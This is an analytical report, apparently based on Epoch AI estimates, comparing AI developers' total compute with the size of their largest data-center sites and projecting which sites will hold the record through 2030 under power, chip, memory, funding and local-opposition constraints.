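A company's total computing power may be a better guide to whether it will train the largest model than the size of its largest site, because the total limits experiments, synthetic data generation and serving users as well as the final training run. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of the computing power five developers used in December 2025, and the largest site available to each at the end of that month. Some of those sites were shared.

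| Developer | Total H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Largest site | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | New Albany, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | Temple, 170,000 | 17% |
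| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | Colossus 2, 278,000 | 45% |

Google best shows why a company's total computing power matters. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025, although Google's largest known site had little more than half the computing power of Fairwater Atlanta. Google had another 140,000 H100-equivalents nearby in Columbus, so it could have matched Fairwater Atlanta by connecting the two sites. SpaceXAI is the opposite case, with the third-largest site in the table but the smallest total.

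The table doesn't settle the question, however. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest-ranked models in November 2026. Eleven months earlier, they ranked first and third by total computing power, but were the top two by largest available site. Two companies picked at random would have a one in ten chance of being the top two and a three in ten chance of both being in the top three, so neither result is strong evidence. The clearest improvement for predicting who will have the best model is to rank sites by user instead of by owner.

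Even a close link between total computing power and good models would not prove that more computing power leads to better models, because a company with a good model can afford more chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), "I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center." Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026.

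The largest site matters most when communication between chips limits a training run. Batches can't grow indefinitely, so adding chips leaves each one less work per step, while exchanging data still takes time. Eventually the chips spend more time moving data than calculating. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* puts this limit at training runs somewhere above 10²⁸ FLOP for the chips of its time. The limit is lower for the H100 than for the older, slower A100, because the H100's memory and connections improved less than its arithmetic speed.

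Astra's estimated training compute is less than 10²⁷ FLOP, and a run of that size can tolerate slow links between sites better than a larger one. A run that used all of Colossus 2 for 100 days could reach about 10²⁸ FLOP. At that scale, a company with all its chips on one campus would have a real advantage over one with the same number spread across several distant sites.

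## Projecting the next record and checking it against limits

There are two ways to project the record for the largest site. One is to extend the fitted line, which requires no knowledge of individual sites but assumes that growth will continue at the same pace. The other is to list the sites under construction, with the size each should reach and when. The list is the better guide for the next year or so, because a site that will open by then is already visible from above. Further ahead, it leaves out sites that nobody has started building.

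### How past projections turned out

Pilz and colleagues extended their 2019–2025 trend to project 500,000 H100-equivalents for June 2026 and 1 million for June 2027. Multiplying Colossus's 200,000 in June 2025 by 2.54 each year gives 508,000 and 1.29 million, which round to these figures.

Both projections were too low. By current estimates, New Carlisle held the record with 686,000 until mid-June 2026, when Colossus 2 reached 1.112 million. The record therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.2 times the projection. The line fitted to the recent record smooths out such jumps and gives 830,000 for mid-June, 1.6 times the projection. By late November 2026 the record had passed 1.29 million, about seven months earlier than projected.

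The projection started too low, since New Carlisle probably had 300,000 H100-equivalents in late June 2025. On a logarithmic scale, the low starting point accounts for about half of the gap a year later (ln 1.5 ÷ ln 2.2), and faster growth accounts for the rest.

Pilz and colleagues measured computing performance at 16-bit precision, while Epoch AI's database uses 8-bit. So far this hasn't affected counts of H100-equivalents, because the H100 and the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 speed up by the same factor at 8 bits. Nvidia's Rubin chips speed up more. By Nesov's figure, a site full of them has 4.4 ÷ 2 = 2.2 times as many H100-equivalents at 8 bits as at 16, so comparing such a site in 2028 with the 2025 projection means first dividing its 8-bit count by 2.2.

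Forecasts based on construction have erred in the other direction. In November 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would probably pass 1 GW of total facility power in 2026. The table compares the dates it expected then with the latest timelines. Facility power is estimated as 1.2 times IT power for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, 1.4 times IT power for Colossus 2, and 147 MW per building for Abilene. Delays are measured from the middle of the expected month.

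| Site | Expected | Reached 1 GW | Delay | Time since construction began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 | 2 months | 25 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 4 months | 16 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | never, on current plans | | |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | July 2027, projected | 14 months | 63 months |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 1 November 2026 | 4 months | 29 months |

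No site was on time. The forecasts looked only two to eight months ahead, yet the three sites that have passed 1 GW took 1.4 to 2.2 times as long as expected. An inferred opening date can easily be off by three months, so New Carlisle's delay may not be real, but all five forecasts were too optimistic. The assumed ratio of facility power to IT power matters only for Prometheus, which would pass 1 GW in January 2027 if the ratio were 1.4. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta is complete at about 760 MW.

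The same November forecast put Colossus 2 at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, within about 5% of the current estimate. It was less accurate for Microsoft's Wisconsin site. The first building opened in April 2026, only a month later than forecast, but the expected completion date has moved from September 2027 to May 2028. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) put the site at 3.3 GW by late 2027, while the current plan comes to about 2.7 GW.

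### How to date an unfinished site

Epoch AI assumes by default that a building opens 150 days after its roof is complete. That leaves time to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, the researchers postpone the opening date until they see the equipment.

For buildings without a roof, Epoch AI looks at how long similar buildings took. At New Carlisle, the first 16 buildings took 22 months to open from the stage that the next 14 had reached in May 2026, so Epoch AI expects those 14 to open in March 2028. The comparison is cruder for buildings at earlier stages. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) gives nine buildings that were only graded land in May 2026 the same opening date, 13 May 2028, based on an assumed average build time of two years.

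Epoch AI's researchers often project later dates than the official ones in permits. At Goodnight, a Texas site that Crusoe is building for Google, a filing says the first building will be completed on 12 September 2026. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* (2026) projects mid-December, because Abilene, which has the same style of building, took about eight months from the stage visible at Goodnight in April. For a Stargate site near the Mexican border, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) adds a year to the end date of a stormwater permit, which runs to the end of 2027.

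The last step converts electrical power into computing power, using the chips the owner will probably install at that date. The choice of chips can change the result by a factor of two. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* (2026) describes a site in Iowa that Meta may use. Its first phase has 448 MW and 510,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1,140 per megawatt. The second phase adds 685 MW and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, or about 2,540 per megawatt, presumably because it would open with Rubin chips. If the second phase used the same chips as the first, the whole site would have only 1.29 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus 2 has now.

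### The expected record holders

In June 2026, Epoch AI expected three sites to take the record after Colossus 2: Goodnight, QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana. The table shows the June figures beside the latest ones and adds the other sites that could pass Colossus 2. Sizes are in millions of H100-equivalents at 8 bits.

| Site | Projection in June 2026 | Latest projection | Final IT power (MW) |
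|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1, July 2026 | 2.12, early 2027 | 1,776 |
| Google Cedar Rapids | 0.31, May 2027 | 2.48, date unclear | 582 |
| Goodnight | 2.0, October 2027 | 2.01, October 2027 | 1,006 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5, November 2027 | 2.25, November 2027 | 1,133 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 0.89, February 2027 | 4.53, May 2028 | 2,263 |
| Stargate Shackelford | 0.31, January 2027 | 3.62, late 2028 | 1,400 |
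| Stargate New Mexico | nothing before April 2028 | 5.10, December 2028 | 1,750 |
| Hyperion | 3.7, January 2028 | 2.84, December 2028; 5.24, December 2029 | 2,064 |

The June list shows so little for Wisconsin and the two Stargate sites because it stopped in April 2028. The other differences are revisions. Goodnight's expected size and date have not changed, but it would no longer take the record because Colossus 2 should have slightly more computing power by then, after an expansion that the June list did not include. QTS Cedar Rapids is now expected to be a third smaller. Hyperion will eventually be larger than expected, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) puts the first phase almost a year later than the June list did.

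Google's own site in Cedar Rapids is the least certain entry. Epoch AI's change log gives no new date for the December revision that almost quadrupled its projected size. In July, Epoch AI's *Google Cedar Rapids* (2026) projected three buildings with 261 MW in all, the last of them in May 2027, and mentioned a permit for more than twice as many cooling towers per building as at similar Google sites. The new projection has 2.2 times as much power. Possibly the same three buildings will each use more power, in which case the site could take the record as early as May 2027. But the projection also assumes about 4,270 H100-equivalents per megawatt, nearly twice the figure for Google's new site in Fort Wayne. With chips like those in Fort Wayne, Cedar Rapids would have 1.3 million H100-equivalents, too few to take the record.

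### Where the line and the list part

The next table compares the largest site on the list with the line fitted to the nine records up to May 2026. It leaves out Google Cedar Rapids because its date is missing.

| Date | Largest site on the list | Size (millions) | Fitted line (millions) | Size ÷ line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 | 1.45 | 1.02 |
| 25 February 2027 | Colossus 2, expanded | 2.12 | 1.89 | 1.12 |
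| 15 November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.25 | 4.4 | 0.51 |
| 13 May 2028 | Fairwater Wisconsin | 4.53 | 8.0 | 0.57 |
| 31 December 2028 | Stargate New Mexico | 5.10 | 17 | 0.30 |
| 31 December 2029 | Hyperion | 5.24 | 55 | 0.10 |

The two methods agree until spring 2027. The line passes the expanded Colossus 2 around the start of April, and by mid-July a record of 2.12 million would be below the 90% prediction band. Neither QTS Cedar Rapids nor Fairwater Wisconsin would bring the record back into the band, whose lower edge is about 3.1 million in November 2027 and 5.2 million in May 2028.

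In June, Epoch AI expected a return to the trend, based on its projections for QTS Cedar Rapids and Hyperion. Those two sites have since had the largest cuts to their projections for late 2027 and early 2028. The list now implies growth of about 2.5x a year from August 2024 to the end of 2028, the same rate that Pilz and colleagues found for 2019 to early 2025.

The figures for 2029 and later are a weak guide to the record, because a site that opens then may not exist yet. Colossus 2 passed 1 GW less than 16 months after construction began. A company that broke ground today and built as fast could pass 1 GW around March 2028, so the list should include most new sites that could compete before then. The list is less complete for expansions of existing sites, as Colossus 2 and Google Cedar Rapids have both shown this year.

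How long Colossus 2 leads depends on which of these sites passes it first:

- Google Cedar Rapids, if it reaches its new size on the old schedule, would end the lead in May 2027, after 342 days.
- QTS Cedar Rapids would end it in November 2027, after 518 days.
- Fairwater Wisconsin would end it in May 2028, after 698 days.

QTS Cedar Rapids would be only 6% larger than Colossus 2, a difference far smaller than the error in either estimate. Fairwater Wisconsin would be more than twice as large as Colossus 2, so the next clear change of leader is most likely in 2028. Colossus 2 would then have led for about as long as Summit led the Top500. The nine buildings in Wisconsin are unlikely to all open at once, and each adds about 400,000 H100-equivalents. The site would need only four of them to pass Colossus 2, which could happen some months before May. A delay like those in 2026 would push the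 change later.

Slower growth in the record would also affect training. In November 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run two years later could use 2.5 million H100-equivalents if runs kept growing at their past rate. Apart from Google Cedar Rapids, no site on the list would be that large by then, even if one developer had all of it. Developers would otherwise have to split such a run across several sites, delay it, or make it smaller.

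### What a 2030 record would require

The trend line from Pilz and colleagues reaches 2 million chips, 9 GW of power and $200 billion of hardware in June 2030. By the same calculation as before, a supercomputer on that line would then have 200,000 × 2.54⁵ = 21 million H100-equivalents of computing power at 16 bits.

Extending the line for the recent record gives 95 million H100-equivalents at 8 bits in mid-June 2030. Suppose computing power per megawatt improves by 1.34x a year from the 1,184 at Colossus 2. The site would then need:

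95,000,000 ÷ (1,184 × 1.34³·⁵⁵) ≈ 28,000 MW of IT power

Epoch AI found that the record for electrical power was doubling every ten months, and extending that trend gives a similar 24 GW. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counted just over 23 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide. At Epoch AI's standard cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, a 28 GW site would cost about $1.1 trillion. Nobody is planning a single site close to this size, so growth of 3.3x a year will almost certainly not last until 2030.

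The older projection is a more useful test. Its 9 GW of facility power is about 7.5 GW of IT power. At that size, the standard cost model gives $195 billion for computing hardware and $90 billion for buildings, land and utilities. The hardware estimate nearly matches the $200 billion from Pilz and colleagues, which covers only hardware, so the full price of such a site is closer to $285 billion.

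### Power and build times

Epoch AI estimated in late 2026 that the 99 sites in its database together have about 20.4 GW of facility power. A single 9 GW site would equal 44% of that. To reach 9 GW by mid-2030 from Colossus 2's roughly 1.7 GW, power would have to grow 1.6x a year, which is slower than the record for power has grown so far. But IT power grows only 1.5x a year from Colossus 2 today to Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028. At that pace, the record would reach 9 GW around spring 2031.

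Meta's plans for Hyperion come closest. Louisiana Economic Development's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* puts the campus's eventual IT capacity at 5 GW, or about 6 GW of facility power. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta agreed in March to finance seven gas power plants there, on top of three already approved. The ten plants would have a combined capacity of 7.5 GW, more than 30% of Louisiana's existing grid capacity. The tables above use Epoch AI's projection of 2,064 MW, which is based on only three plants, so the full campus would be well over twice that size.

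Hyperion is also the best evidence that electricity is delaying new data centers. By September 2026, three of its nine buildings were complete and their cooling was almost finished. By the usual rule they would open in early 2027, but Epoch AI expects them to open at the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy plans to have two gas plants with 1,508 MW running next to the campus. At Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, one group of six tents also looked complete in August 2026, but Epoch AI does not expect it to open before July 2028 because its power plant will not be ready sooner.

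Building power plants on site is the usual way to avoid the long wait for a grid connection. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), at least three of the seven US Stargate sites do this with natural gas. This probably saves time but raises costs. The New Mexico site has since switched to fuel cells with a capacity of up to 2.45 GW, and Cleanview, which tracks energy and data center projects, has found no public plan to connect it to the grid. At Goodnight, four buildings will use the grid and two will run only on gas turbines. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that the largest projects proposed in the first half of 2026 still planned to generate all their own power, but that combining grid and on-site power was becoming more common.

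xAI brought in gas turbines at Colossus 2 and had the site above 1 GW in 16 months, compared with 25 for New Carlisle and 29 for Abilene, though it also started with an existing building. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* puts on-site generation there at about 1,300 MW, with more under construction. That is only 4% more than the site's estimated IT power, and cooling alone normally needs a larger margin. xAI has either added turbines since that count or cannot run all of its chips at full power.

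A data center that is short of power can still add computing power by installing more efficient chips. If SpaceXAI filled the 1,246 MW it has today with chips as efficient as those in the Hyperion projection, Colossus 2 would have 3.2 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.475 million. Replacing chips that are less than two years old would be very expensive, but it would be faster than building a power plant. The gain would also be much smaller at 16 bits. Dividing Hyperion's projected 2,540 H100-equivalents per megawatt by 2.2 gives about 1,150, no better than Colossus 2 now. At 16 bits, even a 5 GW Hyperion full of Rubin chips would have less than a third of the 21 million H100-equivalents in the 2025 projection.

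### Chips, memory and packaging

Two million chips for one site no longer seems like a large number. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPUs, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, Broadcom would supply all the computing power planned for Google Cedar Rapids in less than four months.

One site would also need only a modest share of the world's stock. If the stock grows 2.5x a year from 20.2 million H100-equivalents in March 2026, it will reach about 950 million by mid-2030. The 2025 projection of 21 million is in 16-bit equivalents. If the chips resemble Rubin, that would be up to 46 million at 8 bits, or up to 5% of the stock, compared with 3.4% for the record holder in March 2026. The 95 million from the newer line would be 10%.

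AI chips also depend on two steps with few suppliers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the fast memory, and TSMC does most of the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor. Chip sales already reflect any past shortage of either, but they cannot be used to rule out a future one. A shortage would slow the whole industry before it stopped one rich buyer from filling its largest site.

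For the next two years, the type of chip matters more than the number of chips. Most of the projected increase in computing power per megawatt comes from Rubin, and Nvidia had reported no revenue from it for the quarter ending in July 2026. A six-month delay to Rubin could leave QTS Cedar Rapids with too little computing power to take the record, though it would not stop the site from opening.

### Money

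Spending is rising fast enough for a $285 billion site, at least for now. Arnold expects the 14 largest listed data center operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up about 1.7x from a little under $450 billion in 2025. Colossus 2 has cost an estimated $47 billion so far, and the cost of the largest site would also have to grow about 1.7x a year to reach $285 billion by mid-2030. Spread over three years, $285 billion is $95 billion a year, or 13% of what those 14 companies are expected to invest in 2026.

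Funding is the problem. In June 2026, Isabel Juniewicz calculated for Epoch AI that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, further growth depends on borrowing, outside investors or savings. Companies already use such arrangements. The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports that a $27 billion deal finances part of the Hyperion campus without appearing on Meta's balance sheet.

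Published prices for Hyperion range from the $10 billion Meta announced in 2024 to more than $200 billion, but much of that range comes from differences in size and in what the figure includes. Epoch AI's figure of $78 billion covers 2,064 MW and includes chips. At the same cost per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost $190 billion, close to The Next Web's figure. Building 5 GW without chips would cost about $60 billion, so the state's figure of "more than $50 billion" may exclude chips.

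### Local opposition

Local opposition has not yet stopped any likely record holder. Epoch AI's Stargate report mentions a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, and resistance to the site in Saline Township, Michigan. The Lordstown data center would have had at most 0.3 GW. The Michigan site should have 1.4 GW, but two larger Stargate sites are under construction, in Shackelford County, Texas, and in New Mexico. A company that meets resistance in one town can usually move its chips to another, so bans are more likely to spread capacity over several places than to reduce the total. The record for a single site would then grow more slowly, even if the industry kept growing.

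A tenant's change of plan can have the same effect. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided in early 2026 to put the extra capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW. In Epoch AI's June data, Microsoft's part reaches 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027. With Abilene's 1.0 million, a single site would have had 2.5 million, enough to pass Colossus 2, but the two sites now have different owners and neither comes close on its own.

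### Which limit comes first

On present evidence, power will limit the largest site first. At two campuses, Meta has finished or nearly finished buildings that will go without electricity for up to two years. No powered building at one of the largest sites is known to have stood empty for lack of chips, money or a permit, although such a case would be harder to see from outside.

The best argument that money is the tighter limit is that investment has been growing faster than the cash flow behind it. A fall in share prices or a rise in interest rates could stop projects much more suddenly than a late gas turbine, and Arnold mentions nervous stock markets and fears of a bubble. In August, Campbell Hutcheson, also writing for Epoch AI, concluded from Anthropic's expansion that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. That is plausible for 2027 and 2028, because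 most of the sites listed for those years already have owners and builders. Anthropic's expansion is weaker evidence for 2030, because nobody has yet raised the funding that a $285 billion site would need.

Colossus 2 is the main counterexample to the idea that power will limit growth. A company that accepts higher costs and installs its own turbines can apparently have more than 1 GW in well under two years. If others can copy this at several gigawatts, power will make the largest sites more expensive without slowing them much. Hyperion and New Mexico will be the first tests at that size. Training one model across several sites would also make the limit on any single site matter less.

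### How a miss would show early

Each expected record holder has to pass through visible stages before it takes the record. The dates in the table come from the 150-day rule or from how long an earlier building at the same site took.

| Site | Expected | What images or filings should show | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, expansion | February 2027 | a finished roof on Building 3 and three more cooling arrays | already due |
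| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | chillers at Buildings 4–7 and power for the second phase | June 2027 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | steel frames for the nine new buildings | April 2027 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | May 2028 | roofs on all nine | December 2027 |
| Stargate New Mexico | December 2028 | roofs on all four buildings and fuel cells in place | August 2028 |
| Hyperion, first phase | December 2028 | turbines at the two gas plants | mid-2028 |

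Missing cooling equipment is a better signal of whether a site will open on time than installed equipment. The first building at QTS Cedar Rapids had its chillers in October 2025, but Epoch AI does not expect it to open until the end of 2026, 14 months later. In the latest image, all the chillers for the first phase were installed, but many cars and trucks beside the buildings suggested that crews were still testing the systems. At Abilene, Building 6 had no chillers in late March 2026 but had been handed over to OpenAI by 10 September. A site without chillers six months before its opening date can therefore still open on time, but a site without them three months before almost certainly can't.

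Paperwork can reveal a power problem even earlier. A company linked to QTS has asked for 616 MW of grid load in Cedar Rapids, about what the first phase needs, but both phases together would need nearly 1.6 GW. If neither a request for the missing gigawatt nor an on-site power plant appears by mid-2027, the site will probably not take the record that year. Similarly, the regional grid operator in Wisconsin planned for 1,480 MW of Microsoft load in Mount Pleasant, enough for the first two buildings and perhaps three or four more, but not for all eleven.
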